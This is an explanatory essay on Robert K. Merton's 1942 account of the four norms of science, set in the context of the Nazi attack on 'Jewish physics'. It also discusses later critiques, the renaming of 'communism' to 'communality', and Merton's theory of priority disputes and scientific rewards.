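# Robert K. Merton's 1942 essay on the norms of science (CUDOS)

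## What was Merton answering in 1942?

Robert K. Merton (1910–2003) was an American sociologist who taught at Columbia University from 1941 to 1979. Calhoun, in *On Merton's Legacy and Contemporary Sociology*, counts him among the most influential sociologists of the twentieth century, and the sociology of science developed as a specialty largely around his work. One of its founding texts is a twelve-page essay he published in 1942 in the first volume of the *Journal of Legal and Political Sociology*. The essay is now called "The Normative Structure of Science", but sources differ on its original title. A list of his publications in the University of Pennsylvania's *Robert K. Merton* gives "A Note on Science and Democracy", while the 1973 collection in which most people now read it gives "Science and Technology in a Democratic Order".

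In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) describes the ethos of science, the emotionally charged set of values and norms that scientists consider binding on them as scientists. A norm here is a shared standard of what people in a role ought to do, backed by approval and sanction. People can break a norm and still recognize it. Merton names four: universalism (impersonal criteria for judging claims, and careers open to anyone competent), communism (common ownership of findings), disinterestedness (scrutiny by peers that discourages scientists from distorting claims to serve private interests) and organized skepticism (examining every belief by evidence and logic, including sacred ones).

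Merton was responding to what he saw as growing hostility to science. He recalls that, not long before, the economist Thorstein Veblen could still write that Western culture's faith in science was unbounded. Now "local contagions of anti-intellectualism" threatened to become an epidemic. Scientists who had thought of their work as independent of the society around them had to justify it to outsiders again, as natural philosophers had done three centuries before. Merton thought this conflict had made the ethos of science clearer to scientists themselves.

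### The attack on "Jewish physics"

Merton was responding chiefly to Nazi Germany. The essay's notes on Hiroshima and on the Soviet campaign for a "national" science are later additions. He had already written about the German case at length in *Science and the Social Order* (1938), which is the best guide to what he meant by an attack on science.

The dismissals began in 1933. According to Merton, the universities and scientific institutes expelled practically everyone who failed the regime's tests of "Aryan" descent and open sympathy with Nazi aims. The harm to research was partly a side effect of racial policy, since many of those expelled were eminent. Merton's collaborator E. Y. Hartshorne found that the faculties of natural science and medicine lost far more than those of theology and law.

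The doctrine also treated Jewishness as a contamination, so that an "Aryan" who worked with Jewish colleagues, or merely accepted their theories, became suspect too. The regime called such people "white Jews". The most prominent was the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who had publicly called Einstein's relativity a sound basis for further research. In July 1937 the physicist Johannes Stark demanded in the official paper of the SS that the remaining collaborations stop. Merton notes that Stark also objected there to the appointment of three professors who had been "disciples" of non-Aryans.

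Stark and Philipp Lenard, both Nobel laureates, supplied the theory behind this, which they called German or "Aryan" physics. In *German Physics*, Lenard (1936) wanted "spiritual sciences" to stand beside the natural ones, and he believed that Jews belonged to no national body and lacked a creative and national spirit. In *Respect for Facts and Aptitude for Exact Observation*, Stark (1934) portrayed the Jewish scientist as a propagandist who suppresses inconvenient facts and demands faith in his theory as dogma.

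Stark was at first more guarded abroad. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Johannes Stark Flirts with High Nazi Officials* reported an earlier statement of his in the British journal *Nature*, in which he insisted that the government had given Jewish scientists no "exceptional treatment" and had merely reformed the civil service. In 1938 he made the racial argument to the same readers in "The Pragmatic and the Dogmatic Spirit in Physics", the article that Merton cites.

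TIME's *Science* (1938), a column in the American news magazine, summarized Stark's argument. Stark divides physicists into two types. The pragmatist moves from established results to new experimental knowledge. The dogmatist starts from his own ideas or from arbitrary definitions of symbols, publicizes any agreement with experiment, and doubts the experiment when it disagrees. Stark's main example of dogmatism is relativity, which he says rests on an arbitrary definition of space and time coordinates, and another is wave mechanics, with its electron "arbitrarily smeared" around the atom. He claims that the founders of physics from Galileo onward were mostly "Aryans", that Jews are numerous in the dogmatic school, and that Jews have also shown a taste for dogma in theology and Marxism. He concludes that dogmatism must be a general quality of the Jewish spirit. *Nature*'s editors printed this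 without a rebuttal, adding only that they would be surprised if scientists generally accepted such limits as the best way to advance knowledge.

Stark's own examples contradict his argument. Wave mechanics was largely the work of Erwin Schrödinger, whom Stark elsewhere scolded, along with Heisenberg, Max von Laue and Max Planck, for not breaking with Einstein's "Jewish physics". A trait that appears so readily in "Aryans" can hardly be racial, and the term "white Jew" served to explain away such cases.

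Merton was interested in the form of Stark's argument. He quotes Stark's sentence about the founders of physics and points to the words "almost exclusively". With them, Stark concedes that some outsiders did great science, which makes race alone too weak a ground for excluding outsiders. Merton argues that the ideology therefore needs a second part, a distinction between good and bad science that classes the outsiders' work as bad. Even people who rejected impersonal standards everywhere else felt obliged to pretend to follow them here. Merton adds that Stark's contrast resembles one that the French physicist Pierre Duhem drew between German and French science during the First World War. Nationalism in science therefore predated the Nazis and had also arisen in democracies.

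### The essay of 1938

Merton presented "Science and the Social Order" at the American Sociological Society in December 1937. It opens with a remark by the German sociologist Max Weber that belief in the value of scientific truth is a product of particular cultures and not a fact of nature. Merton adds that such a belief can turn into doubt. He then distinguishes two sources of hostility to science. People may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its results or methods damage something they value. Or they may feel that the sentiments scientists live by clash with those of their church, party or state, and find reasons for their hostility afterwards.

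Both were present in Germany, though Merton warns that the Nazis were ambivalent about science and did not reject it outright. Scientific skepticism conflicted with values that demanded unquestioning acceptance, but a modern state needs weapons and industry, and even very abstract research had led to practical uses. Merton's example is Maxwell's speculation about the ether, which led through Hertz's work to wireless communication. The regime therefore shifted funding toward research it could use directly. The rector of Heidelberg declared that whether knowledge was scientific mattered far less than whether it was useful.

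On Merton's analysis, the demand for loyalty made the conflict hard to avoid. A state that claims first place in every part of life requires scientists to drop any professional rule that conflicts with its own. Merton compares the scientists' resistance with that of devout Catholics who opposed the regime's intrusion into religion. Both groups were defending an institution that had acquired its own rules. Here he gives his first list of what the rules of science protect: intellectual honesty, integrity, organized skepticism, disinterestedness and impersonality. Only organized skepticism and disinterestedness appear by name in the 1942 list. Impersonality seems to have passed into universalism, while communism has no counterpart in the earlier list.

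The 1938 essay also covers more than Germany. Merton defends the ideal of pure science because it guards autonomy. Science must not become "the handmaiden of theology or economy or state", he writes in a sentence quoted in Irwin's *Science, Democracy, Social (Dis)order*. Once outsiders judge research by its piety, profit or loyalty, they will tolerate it only as far as it meets those tests. But scientists who hold this ideal also learn to ignore what others do with their discoveries, and people horrified by poison gas then blame chemistry. Merton reports proposals in Britain, France and the US Congress for a moratorium on invention. Workers feared for their skills, and some capitalists for their machinery. He thought all this could feed a revolt against science, though none of it was fascism.

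Merton does see a difference between the two kinds of society. Where power has many centers, hostility to science stays scattered and often latent, and institutions with conflicting values can operate separately. A dictatorship concentrates that hostility and makes it possible to act on it. This is the closest Merton comes to describing a mechanism that links politics to the health of science, and it depends on how concentrated power is, not on whether there are elections.

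### Bernal and the British left

Many of the people who worried about gas and wasted inventions were British scientists on the left. The best known was J. D. Bernal, a physicist and Marxist. The group around him included the biologists Joseph Needham, J. B. S. Haldane and Lancelot Hogben and the mathematician Hyman Levy. They complained that capitalism kept research from serving human needs, which they called "the frustration of science".

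Mendelsohn (1989), in *Robert K. Merton*, places Merton's early work in this setting, alongside the economic crisis of the 1930s and the rise of Nazism, and ties the four norms closely to the setting's political ideals. Enebakk (2007), in *The Three Merton Theses*, follows Mendelsohn and traces the links in detail. Merton had reviewed a book by Julian Huxley and Levy in 1935, and in his dissertation he took from Levy the question of which forces steer scientists toward particular problems. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), Bernal wrote, "In its endeavour, science is communism." Merton reviewed that book favorably in 1941. A year later he included communism among his norms and cited Bernal in the footnotes to the passage. Decades later, Merton described himself as one of Bernal's "students-at-a-distance", and his younger self as "a dedicated socialist".

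One piece of this evidence is weak. Enebakk places the 1937 talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the sister body of a British association that the radicals had recently stirred up, but according to the note on Merton's printed article, he gave it to the American Sociological Society. The rest of the evidence does not depend on where he spoke, and Merton plainly read these authors and borrowed from them.

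He may not have shared their conclusions. Turner (2007), in *Merton's 'Norms' in Political and Intellectual Context*, reads both essays as a liberal argument in the language of the left. On this reading, Merton follows Weber in holding that science and politics each have their own ethos. He was arguing against the left's idea that science could serve as a model for society, and against the American left's view that complex societies need regulation but science should be free of control. According to Turner, Merton replied that science already polices itself intensely, and that it needs protection because democratic demands might one day conflict with its ethos.

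Both readings find some support in the 1942 essay. Merton puts "communism" in quotation marks and says he means it in a "nontechnical and extended sense". He lists responses to the clash between shared knowledge and private patents, including scientists who patent their work to keep it available, scientists who become entrepreneurs, and Bernal's socialism, but he endorses none of them. This caution fits Turner's reading. Yet Merton also says flatly that the communism of science is incompatible with treating technology as private property in a capitalist economy, and that laissez-faire democracy lets some groups accumulate unearned advantages until political authority has to step in. A liberal who wanted only to be left alone would not have written that. Enebakk and Mendelsohn seem right about where Merton found his materials and his sense of grievance, and Turner about the main argument,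 which defends the independence of science without asking society to copy it. Turner's point about the danger from democratic demands has the least support in the 1942 essay, since the threat Merton names in his closing sentence is "modern totalitarian society".

### What the essay claims about democracy

Merton's claim about democracy is more modest than its reputation suggests. He calls it a "provisional assumption" that "science is afforded opportunity for development in a democratic order" whose values fit the ethos of science. He immediately adds that science is not confined to democracies and lists patrons as evidence. Two Medici sponsored the Accademia del Cimento in Florence, Charles II chartered the Royal Society, Louis XIV's reign produced the Académie des Sciences, Frederick I endowed the Berlin Academy, and Peter the Great founded the academy in St. Petersburg. In a footnote,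 Merton also cites Alexis de Tocqueville's doubt that the passion for science would grow as easily in democracies as in aristocracies.

Merton asks where science develops most fully, and he expresses this as the ratio of scientific achievement to scientific potential. The question is sensible, but the ratio is very hard to measure because nobody can observe the discoveries a society might have made but did not. Merton offers no way of estimating them, and he admits that the comparative studies he would need are "few and scattered". He argues instead that democracy fits science, because both hold, at least officially, that people should be judged by their achievements rather than their birth. The fit is only partial, since the democracies he knew were capitalist and he thought capitalism conflicted with one of the four norms.

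The philosopher Heather Douglas accepts that democracies may be better for science but objects that the parallel between science and democracy hides important differences. In research, someone eventually has to answer a serious objection, and a person who never engages with objections is no longer taking part. A politician may ignore an objection or repeat the same line all year, because the real audience is the voters, who can remove a politician they find unresponsive. Politics also needs votes, which bind people who remain unconvinced, whereas a research debate stops when the people still in it are persuaded. Political groups may keep outsiders away from their meetings and leave their limits unspoken, while limits on research should be public, precise and reasoned. Douglas's example of a bad limit is the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred the US Centers for Disease Control from funding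 research that would promote gun control and in practice scared researchers away from studying gun violence altogether. On this account, science becomes politicized when people apply the rules of politics inside it.

The objection is a good one, but Merton did not quite make the claim it targets. He wrote that the two sets of values fit together, not that they were the same, and if Turner is right, Merton took their difference for granted. The objection does count against readers who infer from the essay that science improves as its procedures become more like those of a parliament. Douglas's contrast may also be too sharp, since it compares the ideals of research with the habits of electoral politics, and many democrats think that politicians *ought* to answer their critics.

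In *Merton Redux*, published in the policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* in spring 2026, the sociologists Natalie B. Aviles and Janet Vertesi respond to the second Trump administration's cuts to research and its attempts to centralize control of the science agencies. They propose reading Merton's norms as a prescription for protecting science from the state. In their view, the United States built something like Merton's scheme after the war, when it spread funding decisions across agencies, peer reviewers and advisory panels so that no single office could direct them all. They concede that, as far as they know, Merton did not directly advise on the founding of these agencies, so their case rests on the resemblance between his scheme and the postwar system.

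Aviles and Vertesi also bring up the 2025 executive order on "Gold Standard Science". They write that its language appears to support Merton's norms, but that many professionals feel it violates their sense of how scientific advice should relate to a democratic state. They quote no clause of the order and do not say how many people feel this way.

Their reading is a fair use of Merton, but it overstates what he wrote. Their quotations about Germany come from his 1938 essay, where he does argue that science is stable only when it has adequate defenses against changes imposed from outside. But he ends that essay by saying that it offers no program of action against these threats. In 1942 he says that he infers the norms from what scientists do, write and get indignant about, so the norms are primarily findings about a profession and only secondarily advice to a government.

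The magazine printed two replies that summer, under the title *Autonomy Is the Pulsing Heart of Science*. The first largely agrees. It argues that Merton and Vannevar Bush, the engineer whose 1945 report shaped postwar research funding, both refused to let governments dictate to scientists. The second, whose writer has published a book on postwar research policy, objects. It points out that the shield did not hold, and argues that the insulation scientists enjoyed after the war may have helped to break it by making them arrogant and careless of public opinion. It adds that peer review let high-status scientists make thinly supported claims with little challenge. The reply mentions polls but gives no figures, so its causal claim remains a conjecture. Merton had made a similar conjecture in 1938. He warned that research was becoming unintelligible to the public, and that people who had to take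 relativity on trust would find the racial myths of totalitarian speakers easier to follow and think them just as scientific.

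## What do the four norms require, and why does Merton think they bind scientists?

People use the word "science" for certain methods, the knowledge those methods have produced, and the values and customs of scientists. Merton limits his essay to the values and customs. He asks what chemists expect of one another, for example, not how they should run an experiment. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of the 1973 collection, Storer defends this kind of restriction as a strategy for the early stages of an inquiry. He argues that separating how scientists behave from the details of what they discover helps, if only because it reduces the number of variables.

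Nobody had written these norms down as a code, so Merton infers them, and his best evidence is scientists' indignation when someone breaks them. Scientists' behavior alone doesn't show whether they are following a norm or a habit. Chemists might all publish only because publishing gets them jobs, but if they are also angry at a colleague who withholds results, they are treating publication as a duty. Merton quotes the French writer Albert Bayet, who said that the morality of science has had no theorists but has had its craftsmen. Merton also complains that Bayet soon stops describing and starts preaching.

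Scientists aim to extend certified knowledge, which Merton defines as "empirically confirmed and logically consistent statements of regularities". Such statements are in effect predictions. The technical rules of science require reliable evidence, without which scientists could not go on predicting correctly, and logical consistency, without which they could not predict systematically. Merton says that the moral rules also derive from the goal and the methods. He thinks they bind scientists both because they help people reach the goal and because scientists believe them "right and good".

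So science has these norms because they are useful, but individual scientists keep to them even when breaking them would benefit them because they believe in them. Scientists learn the norms through instruction and example, and colleagues enforce them with sanctions. To varying degrees, scientists also internalize the norms, forming what Merton calls a scientific conscience. In a footnote to his 1938 essay, Merton writes that resentment and scorn toward offenders work "almost automatically" to keep the existing order stable.

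When Merton says the norms bind, he is reporting that scientists feel bound, not trying to prove that they ought to. Hillmert (2021), in *The "Normative Structure" of Social Science*, adds that Merton judges the norms by what they do for science as a whole over the long run, so even a breach that harms nobody can seem dangerous. That is a reasonable way to defend a rule, but showing that a norm helps knowledge grow does not show that a different norm would help less, and Merton does not compare his four with any alternatives.

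### Universalism

Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria fixed in advance, namely whether it agrees with observation and with previously confirmed knowledge. The claimant's race, nationality, religion, class and personal qualities are irrelevant. Merton's example is the Haber process, an industrial method of making ammonia invented by Fritz Haber, a chemist from a Jewish family. Merton writes that a Nuremberg decree cannot invalidate the process and that someone who hates the English cannot repeal the law of gravitation.

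This example is weaker evidence than it seems. Ammonia forms under the right conditions no matter who describes them, but the norm concerns how chemists treat the description, and they could refuse to read it. A country that rejected Haber's chemistry would go short of fertilizer and explosives, which gives it a practical reason to follow the norm. That pressure is much weaker when a theory has no visible use, which may be part of the reason Stark and Lenard attacked relativity but not the chemistry of ammonia.

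In a footnote he added after the war, Merton answers a 1948 Soviet editorial that called universal, classless science a fiction. He thinks the editorial confuses two issues. In his view, a nation's culture may well lead its scientists to notice some problems and neglect others, but it does not determine whether their answers are valid. He says universalistic criteria settle competing claims "sooner or later", but gives no timeframe.

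Merton knew that eminent scientists had broken this norm. In 1914 ninety-three German scientists and scholars, among them Haber, Max Planck, Paul Ehrlich and Wilhelm Ostwald, signed a manifesto defending their country's conduct in the war. According to Merton, this set off a dispute in which German, French and English scholars presented their politics as science and accused enemy colleagues of nationalistic bias, trading favors, dishonesty, incompetence and lack of creative ability. The French biologist Félix Le Dantec claimed to have discovered that Ehrlich and August Weismann had committed typically German frauds.

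Merton argues that even this episode supports the norm, because the accusers reaffirmed it by condemning the breach. Nationalistic bias is a reproach only among people who think scientists should be free of it, and others would call it patriotism.

Whether that works depends on how the accused reply. Suppose a French chemist accuses a German one of favoring German results. If the German denies it or makes excuses, both of them accept that favoritism is wrong, and the quarrel is good evidence of a shared standard. If the German answers that a German chemist *ought* to favor German results, the accusation is evidence only of what the French chemist thinks. It may not even be evidence of that, because people also accuse their enemies of things they would happily do themselves. In that case the accuser is only counting on the audience to believe in the norm.

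A further worry is that an argument of this kind could protect any norm from refutation. Merton counts both obedience and condemned breaches as evidence for universalism. He also counts the Nazi distinction between good "Aryan" and bad "Jewish" physics, on the ground that its inventors were paying lip service to impersonal standards. Breaches that no one minds would still count against him, but they are hard to find in published polemics, since people seldom write about what does not bother them. Breaches that people openly defend would count too, and Merton had already found some. A footnote to the 1938 essay quotes Ernst Krieck, a Nazi theorist of education, who paid no lip service to impersonal standards and announced that science, like law and the economy, would give up "the fiction of an enfeebled neutrality".

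Merton could reply that Krieck spoke for a party, not scientists. That seems fair in Krieck's case, but the reply works only if we can say who counts as a scientist without first checking whether they accept the norms. The argument from condemned breaches is therefore sound for the quarrels of 1914, in which both sides appealed to the same standard. It cannot show that scientists everywhere accept that standard, or that they could never abandon it.

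Universalism also requires that scientific careers be open to anyone competent. Merton's reason is again the goal of science, because excluding able people slows the growth of knowledge. Hillmert concludes that universalism is not primarily a matter of justice. That is right about Merton's reasoning, though Merton adds that expediency and morality coincide here. His example is John Graunt, a London tradesman and a pioneer of population statistics. When the Royal Society seemed inclined to keep Graunt out, Charles II reproved it and told the fellows to admit any more such tradesmen they found. This is an odd example for Merton to choose, because it shows a king enforcing the norm on scientists.

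Merton admits that scientists may exclude people of lower status. He thinks this creates an "unstable situation", because those who exclude others then need excuses like Stark's. His list of irrelevant attributes does not include sex, but the exclusion of women shows how long such a situation can last. The Royal Society, founded in 1660, elected its first women as fellows in 1945.

### Communism

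Merton argues that scientists' findings belong to the community because scientists build on one another's work. Boyle's law carries its discoverer's name, but that gives neither Boyle nor his heirs any special right to use the law or to stop others from using it. A discoverer keeps only recognition and esteem, which is why scientists care so much about who was first.

Merton reads Newton's remark about seeing farther by standing on the shoulders of giants as acknowledging his debt to earlier scientists. He notes that Newton inherited the remark, versions of which go back at least to the twelfth century.

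Common ownership implies a duty to publish, because findings nobody else knows about add nothing to the common stock. Merton illustrates the duty with Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. Cavendish may have been modest, but Aldous Huxley wrote that admiration for his genius is mixed with disapproval, since "we feel that such a man is selfish and anti-social." Merton thinks these adjectives show that Huxley believed Cavendish owed his discoveries to others, since people do not call someone antisocial for being shy.

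The inference is good, but Huxley was a novelist, as Merton concedes, and the essay is supposed to be about what scientists feel. A footnote offers better evidence, a passage by the French naturalist Réaumur that Merton takes from Bernal. Réaumur had published methods for converting iron into steel, and some people found it strange that he had revealed secrets. He replied by asking whether our discoveries are really so much our own that the public has no right to them, and said that people who improve the sciences and arts should regard themselves as citizens of the whole world. Réaumur was a working scientist, and he states the norm as a duty. The passage also shows that, in the early eighteenth century, he still had to defend the norm against people who expected secrecy.

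The norm conflicts with private property in technology. Merton quotes an 1897 American court decision, *U.S. v. American Bell Telephone Co.*, according to which an invention is the inventor's "absolute property" and the inventor may withhold knowledge of it from the public. He also points out an inconsistency in medicine. Physicians had long frowned on colleagues who took out patents, yet many people who accepted the sharing of medical knowledge without question rejected socialized medical practice.

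Merton does not separate open communication from common use here, though the difference matters for how far the norm reaches. An inventor who keeps a process secret breaks the duty to publish, while one who patents it has to describe it in public and in exchange gets the right to stop others from using it for a time. Patents therefore conflict with common use much more than with open communication. Merton has grounds for objecting to both secrecy and patents, since Boyle's law is of little value to anyone who may read it but not apply it. But a scientist could consistently accept the duty to publish and still take out patents.

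### Disinterestedness

Merton's norm of disinterestedness concerns how science as an institution controls "a wide range of motives", which he considers distinctive of science. Readers often take the norm to mean that scientists are, or should be, selfless, a reading Merton rejects. People have credited scientists with a passion for knowledge, idle curiosity and concern for humanity, but he thinks the search for a special scientific motive was a mistake from the start.

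A physicist who reports disappointing data out of conscience behaves disinterestedly in Merton's sense. So does one who wants a prize and reports such data because other laboratories will repeat the measurement, and being caught in a false claim would end any hope of winning. Only the first has an admirable motive, but both follow the norm. Once the institution of science demands such conduct and punishes departures from it, conforming is in scientists' own interest. Those who have internalized the norm will also suffer inner conflict if they break it.

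Merton expects some scientists to be vain or greedy, so stories about them do not refute him. Refuting him would require showing that such scientists can regularly distort their claims without facing consequences.

By 1942 Merton relied much less on the scientist's state of mind, and much more on scrutiny by colleagues, than he had in his 1938 essay. According to the historian Robert Proctor's summary, quoted in First Things' *Purity and objectivity*, the 1938 essay argued that scientists who fail to ignore the wider context of their research run a greater risk of bias and error. In a footnote to that essay, Merton supports the argument with neurology, citing the physiologist E. D. Adrian, who held that people need some interest in order to discriminate well but fall into stereotyped behavior when the interest is too strong.

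Modern summaries of disinterestedness can leave out Merton's point about institutional control by peers. The recent essay in Issues in Science and Technology summarizes the norm as "against ideology", which covers only what scientists should oppose. Hillmert keeps the institutional point but adds that scientists should gain nothing personally except reputation. Merton sets no such rule about income; he is concerned with whether private interests distort claims.

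#### The argument from the absence of fraud

Merton supports this account with what he calls the "virtual absence of fraud in the annals of science". He thinks fraud is rare because fellow experts can check scientific results, which puts scientists under policing "perhaps unparalleled in any other field of activity". He finds no satisfactory evidence for the explanation some people had given, that science attracts unusually honest recruits. Competition gives scientists reasons to cheat, but the checking leaves them little opportunity. He allows that they can still promote themselves through cliques or by publishing a lot of trivial work.

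The explanation is attractive because it does not depend on a flattering assumption about scientists. But it does assume that fraud in science is rare, which the historical record cannot establish. The annals of science contain only the frauds that someone detected, and a successful fraud looks exactly like an honest result. If nine cases were recorded, scientists could have committed ten frauds or nine hundred. Surveys that asked scientists about misconduct came decades later. Merton also gives no figures for the other occupations he compares with science.

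Merton also moves rather quickly from the fact that scientists *can* check a result to the claim that they do. Repeating an experiment takes time and money, and if esteem goes to those who add something new, a careful repetition earns little of it. A weaker version of the argument still holds. When a false result matters to later work, people who rely on it will run into trouble and eventually drop it, perhaps putting it down to honest error. False claims could then be "ineffective", as Merton says, even if fraud were fairly common. But in that case the use of results by others protects the body of knowledge, which does not show that the individual scientists were honest.

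#### Borrowed authority

Peer control works only where peers are the audience. Physicians and lawyers could exploit their clients, who cannot judge their work. Scientists mostly address other experts, and Merton thinks this makes quackery even less likely among them than among physicians and lawyers. This protection weakens when scientists address the public.

Lay people trust science largely because technology works. They can see that a radio plays but cannot check the physics behind it, so they cannot tell when someone only sounds scientific. Merton concludes that the achievements of science make the public *more* open to "new mysticisms expressed in apparently scientific terms". His example, as in 1938, is the racial myths of totalitarian speakers.

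This is a limit on disinterestedness, and Merton may have drawn it too narrowly. He writes as if the danger came from people who borrow other people's authority. Stark and Lenard had earned their own authority with Nobel Prizes, and they used it to support a racial doctrine unrelated to the prizes.

### Organized skepticism

Organized skepticism, the last norm, requires scientists to suspend judgment and to examine beliefs by evidence and logic. The suspension is temporary, so a scientist who kept doubting after the evidence was in would not be following the norm any better. The word "organized" suggests that the doubt is a shared duty rather than a matter of temperament, but Merton says little about who organizes it. Hillmert notes that the essay makes little explicit reference to scientific organizations between the individual and the whole community. Merton could discuss the norm in only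 two paragraphs because his 1938 essay had covered the subject, and the reprint still refers readers to that essay as "the preceding chapter", its place in his later collections.

This norm causes more trouble outside science than the others because it exempts no subject from scrutiny. Merton observed in 1938 that most institutions ask for faith, while science makes a virtue of skepticism. Following the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, he distinguishes the sacred, which people must treat with uncritical respect, from the profane, which they may examine freely. Scientists examine both. A scholar may ask who wrote a scripture that a church regards as sacred, and when. An archaeologist may dig for evidence about a nation's origins even if the government demands loyalty to one account of them. A chemist may test a river for pollution from a factory even if the company treats its right to run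 the factory as settled.

Other institutions can object to scientific skepticism before it produces an unwelcome result. According to Merton, their opposition often comes from a vague fear that skepticism threatens "the current distribution of power". He thought resistance from organized religion had become less important than that from economic and political groups. Conflict sharpens when scientists begin to study a subject on which another institution already has fixed attitudes, or when another institution extends its control over science.

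In 1938 Merton had insisted that much of this conflict is psychological and not logical, since finding out how a belief arose does not make it false. He blames some scientists for obscuring this. In a footnote, he writes that the "unsophisticated scientist" forgets that skepticism is primarily a rule of method and lets it spill over into values generally. Such a scientist calls a flag or a ritual "untrue" and overlooks what it does for the people who share it.

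That is sensible about flags, but less reassuring when an institution bases its authority on factual claims. The Nazi state claimed that races differed in their capacity for science. Anyone who tested that claim honestly could contradict the state directly, and tact about symbols would not have removed the conflict.

In another footnote from 1938, Merton gives an example of doubt applied selectively. He observes that Nazi theorists had borrowed the sociology of knowledge, the study of how people's social position shapes their ideas, to discredit "liberal" and "non-Aryan" science as the product of its makers' circumstances. The same reasoning applied to their own doctrine, but they declared the Führer and his people infallible, an exemption that organized skepticism forbids.

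Schendzielorz and Reinhart (2021) argue in *Democratic and Scientific Ethos* that much of the explanatory power of the four norms depends on Merton's wider picture of a social order in which science is embedded. Organized skepticism supports their argument, because as a rule of method it is close to a truism and becomes sociologically interesting only when it threatens the interests of churches, governments and companies.

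### From publication to acceptance

Merton says that organized skepticism is "variously interrelated" with the other norms but does not explain how. In an invented example, a chemist at a small college finds that a common food preservative turns into a poison when heated. She can get no credit for a discovery that nobody knows about, so she publishes it, along with her method. Other chemists can then test her finding.

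A famous laboratory abroad has long maintained that the preservative is stable, and its director wants her to be wrong. Universalism forbids the director to dismiss her claim because of her college or nationality, so the laboratory has to test it by heating the preservative. Until then, its chemists should neither accept the claim nor reject it. If they find the poison too, the director may be tempted to hide the result, but other groups are running the same test and would probably expose a false denial. The director therefore confirms her finding reluctantly, which is enough to satisfy disinterestedness.

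The manufacturer protests that the preservative has been on sale for thirty years. The norms of science do not bind the company, and it may be able to keep selling it. But thirty years of sales are no reason for chemists to stop asking whether the preservative is safe. As more laboratories confirm the result, they begin to rely on it in their own work. They cite the woman who found it but do not need her permission to use it.

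If she had kept her method secret, the other laboratories could not have checked her result properly. If chemists had trusted only their compatriots, the foreign confirmation would have persuaded nobody at home. It was also partly luck that a rival with a grudge was willing to spend a month on her experiment. A duller finding that threatened nobody's reputation might have gone into the textbooks without anyone else repeating the experiment.

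## How did the norms acquire a theory of rewards and the name CUDOS?

The 1942 essay did not use the name CUDOS, and it only sketched how science rewards people who follow its norms. Merton developed the theory of rewards in later work. He and others also changed the essay's title, its footnotes and the name of one norm.

### One essay under several titles

"A Note on Science and Democracy" and "Science and Technology in a Democratic Order" are titles for the same 1942 article, since the University of Pennsylvania's list and Merton's 1973 reprint both place it on pages 115 to 126 of the journal's first volume. The list and Turner's (2007) encyclopedia entry, *Scientific Norms/Counternorms*, use the shorter title. *Merton's norms and the Scientific Ethos*, from BITSS, a Berkeley group that promotes transparency in social science, combines the two as "A Note on Science and Technology in a Democratic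 Order". The shorter title suits the essay better because Merton discusses little technology apart from patents, but that is weak evidence of what the journal printed, which only the original volume could settle.

Merton reprinted the essay in 1949 as "Science and Democratic Social Structure", in his book *Social Theory and Social Structure*. In the 1973 collection *The Sociology of Science* it became "The Normative Structure of Science", which dropped the reference to democracy. There it comes last in the part on norms, just before a part on the reward system. People who first read it in that collection will naturally see it as half of a general theory of science, and may treat its politics as background.

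In the 1973 text, Merton marks the footnotes on Hiroshima and Soviet science as later additions. Two other later footnotes are unmarked and can be recognized only because they cite Talcott Parsons's *The Social System* (1951) and a 1953 edition of Martin Gardner's *In the Name of Science*. According to Calhoun, Merton habitually revised his essays after publishing them, so anyone who wants his exact 1942 wording needs the original journal version.

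### "Communism" becomes "communality"

In 1952 the sociologist Bernard Barber renamed the norm of communism "communality" in his book *Science and the Social Order*, which has the same title as Merton's 1938 essay. Merton mentions the change in passing in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) and calls Barber's word "less connotational".

The connotation was probably political. Senator Joseph McCarthy was then accusing American officials of communist sympathies, so a sociologist had good reason to avoid saying that scientists practiced communism. This explanation is inferred from the date, since Merton does not mention McCarthy there. BITSS similarly attributes scientists' general preference for the newer word to the political and economic associations of "communism."

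Merton knew the political climate well. Calhoun notes that he co-wrote a defense of the freedom to read in the wake of McCarthyism. Yet he kept "communism", in quotation marks, in the 1973 reprint. In 1988 he remarked that scientists had been giving according to their abilities and taking according to their needs long before Marx adopted the slogan. The milder word "communality" also loses part of the meaning, because Merton's norm concerns who owns a finding, and "communality" can suggest little more than a friendly willingness to share.

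### Why scientists fight over who was first

Scientists quarrel bitterly over who made a discovery, which is puzzling if findings belong to everyone. Merton explained briefly in 1942 that recognition is all a discoverer keeps, and he quoted Newton's complaint that natural philosophy was "an impertinently litigious Lady". He developed this explanation in "Priorities in Scientific Discovery", his presidential address to the American Sociological Society in 1957.

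Merton begins by showing how common fights over credit for discoveries were, even among the greatest scientists. Galileo accused rivals of stealing his discoveries. Newton fought Robert Hooke over optics and gravitation, and Leibniz over the calculus. As president of the Royal Society, Newton packed the committee that judged his dispute with Leibniz and secretly directed its work.

Merton attributes these disputes to a norm about giving credit rather than to vanity, either in human beings generally or in the kind of people who take up science. Modest scientists also got into these disputes, and friends with little to gain often pressed a claim harder than the discoverer did. Merton treats their indignation as evidence for a norm, as he had treated indignation in 1942, because they thought someone had broken a rule.

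He explains the rule by the goal of science, which is to extend knowledge. Scientists' role therefore requires them to find something new, and recognition from competent colleagues assures them that they have done so. A scientist who comes second loses that assurance, even after doing the same work independently. *The Reward System of Science*, a 2017 journal editorial, quotes Merton's conclusion that science has "an elaborate system for allocating rewards" to people who live up to its norms.

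Recognition therefore serves as a reward. In 1988 Merton ranked its forms. The highest is an era named after a scientist, such as the Newtonian or the Darwinian. Below it come the Nobel Prize, named laws and constants, medals and membership of learned societies. The most common and most basic form is a citation. Merton thought that salary, promotion and the other external rewards derive from recognition. Scientists can gain wide recognition only by making their work known, and they establish a claim to a finding by making it freely available to others.

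Merton and his collaborator Harriet Zuckerman traced this bargain to the seventeenth century, when Henry Oldenburg, who edited the Royal Society's new *Transactions*, persuaded secretive natural philosophers to disclose their results by guaranteeing them credit. The bargain also obliges readers to cite the work they use, and colleagues treat failure to do so as theft. Merton adds that even Marx, who wanted to abolish private ownership of productive property, fiercely defended this kind of property.

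### Originality, humility and cheating

The 1957 address adds two demands to the original four norms. Originality requires scientists to contribute something new, and humility requires them to admit how much they owe to others and how little they have achieved. The two are hard to combine because a scientist has to claim a discovery to get credit for it but is also expected to be modest about it.

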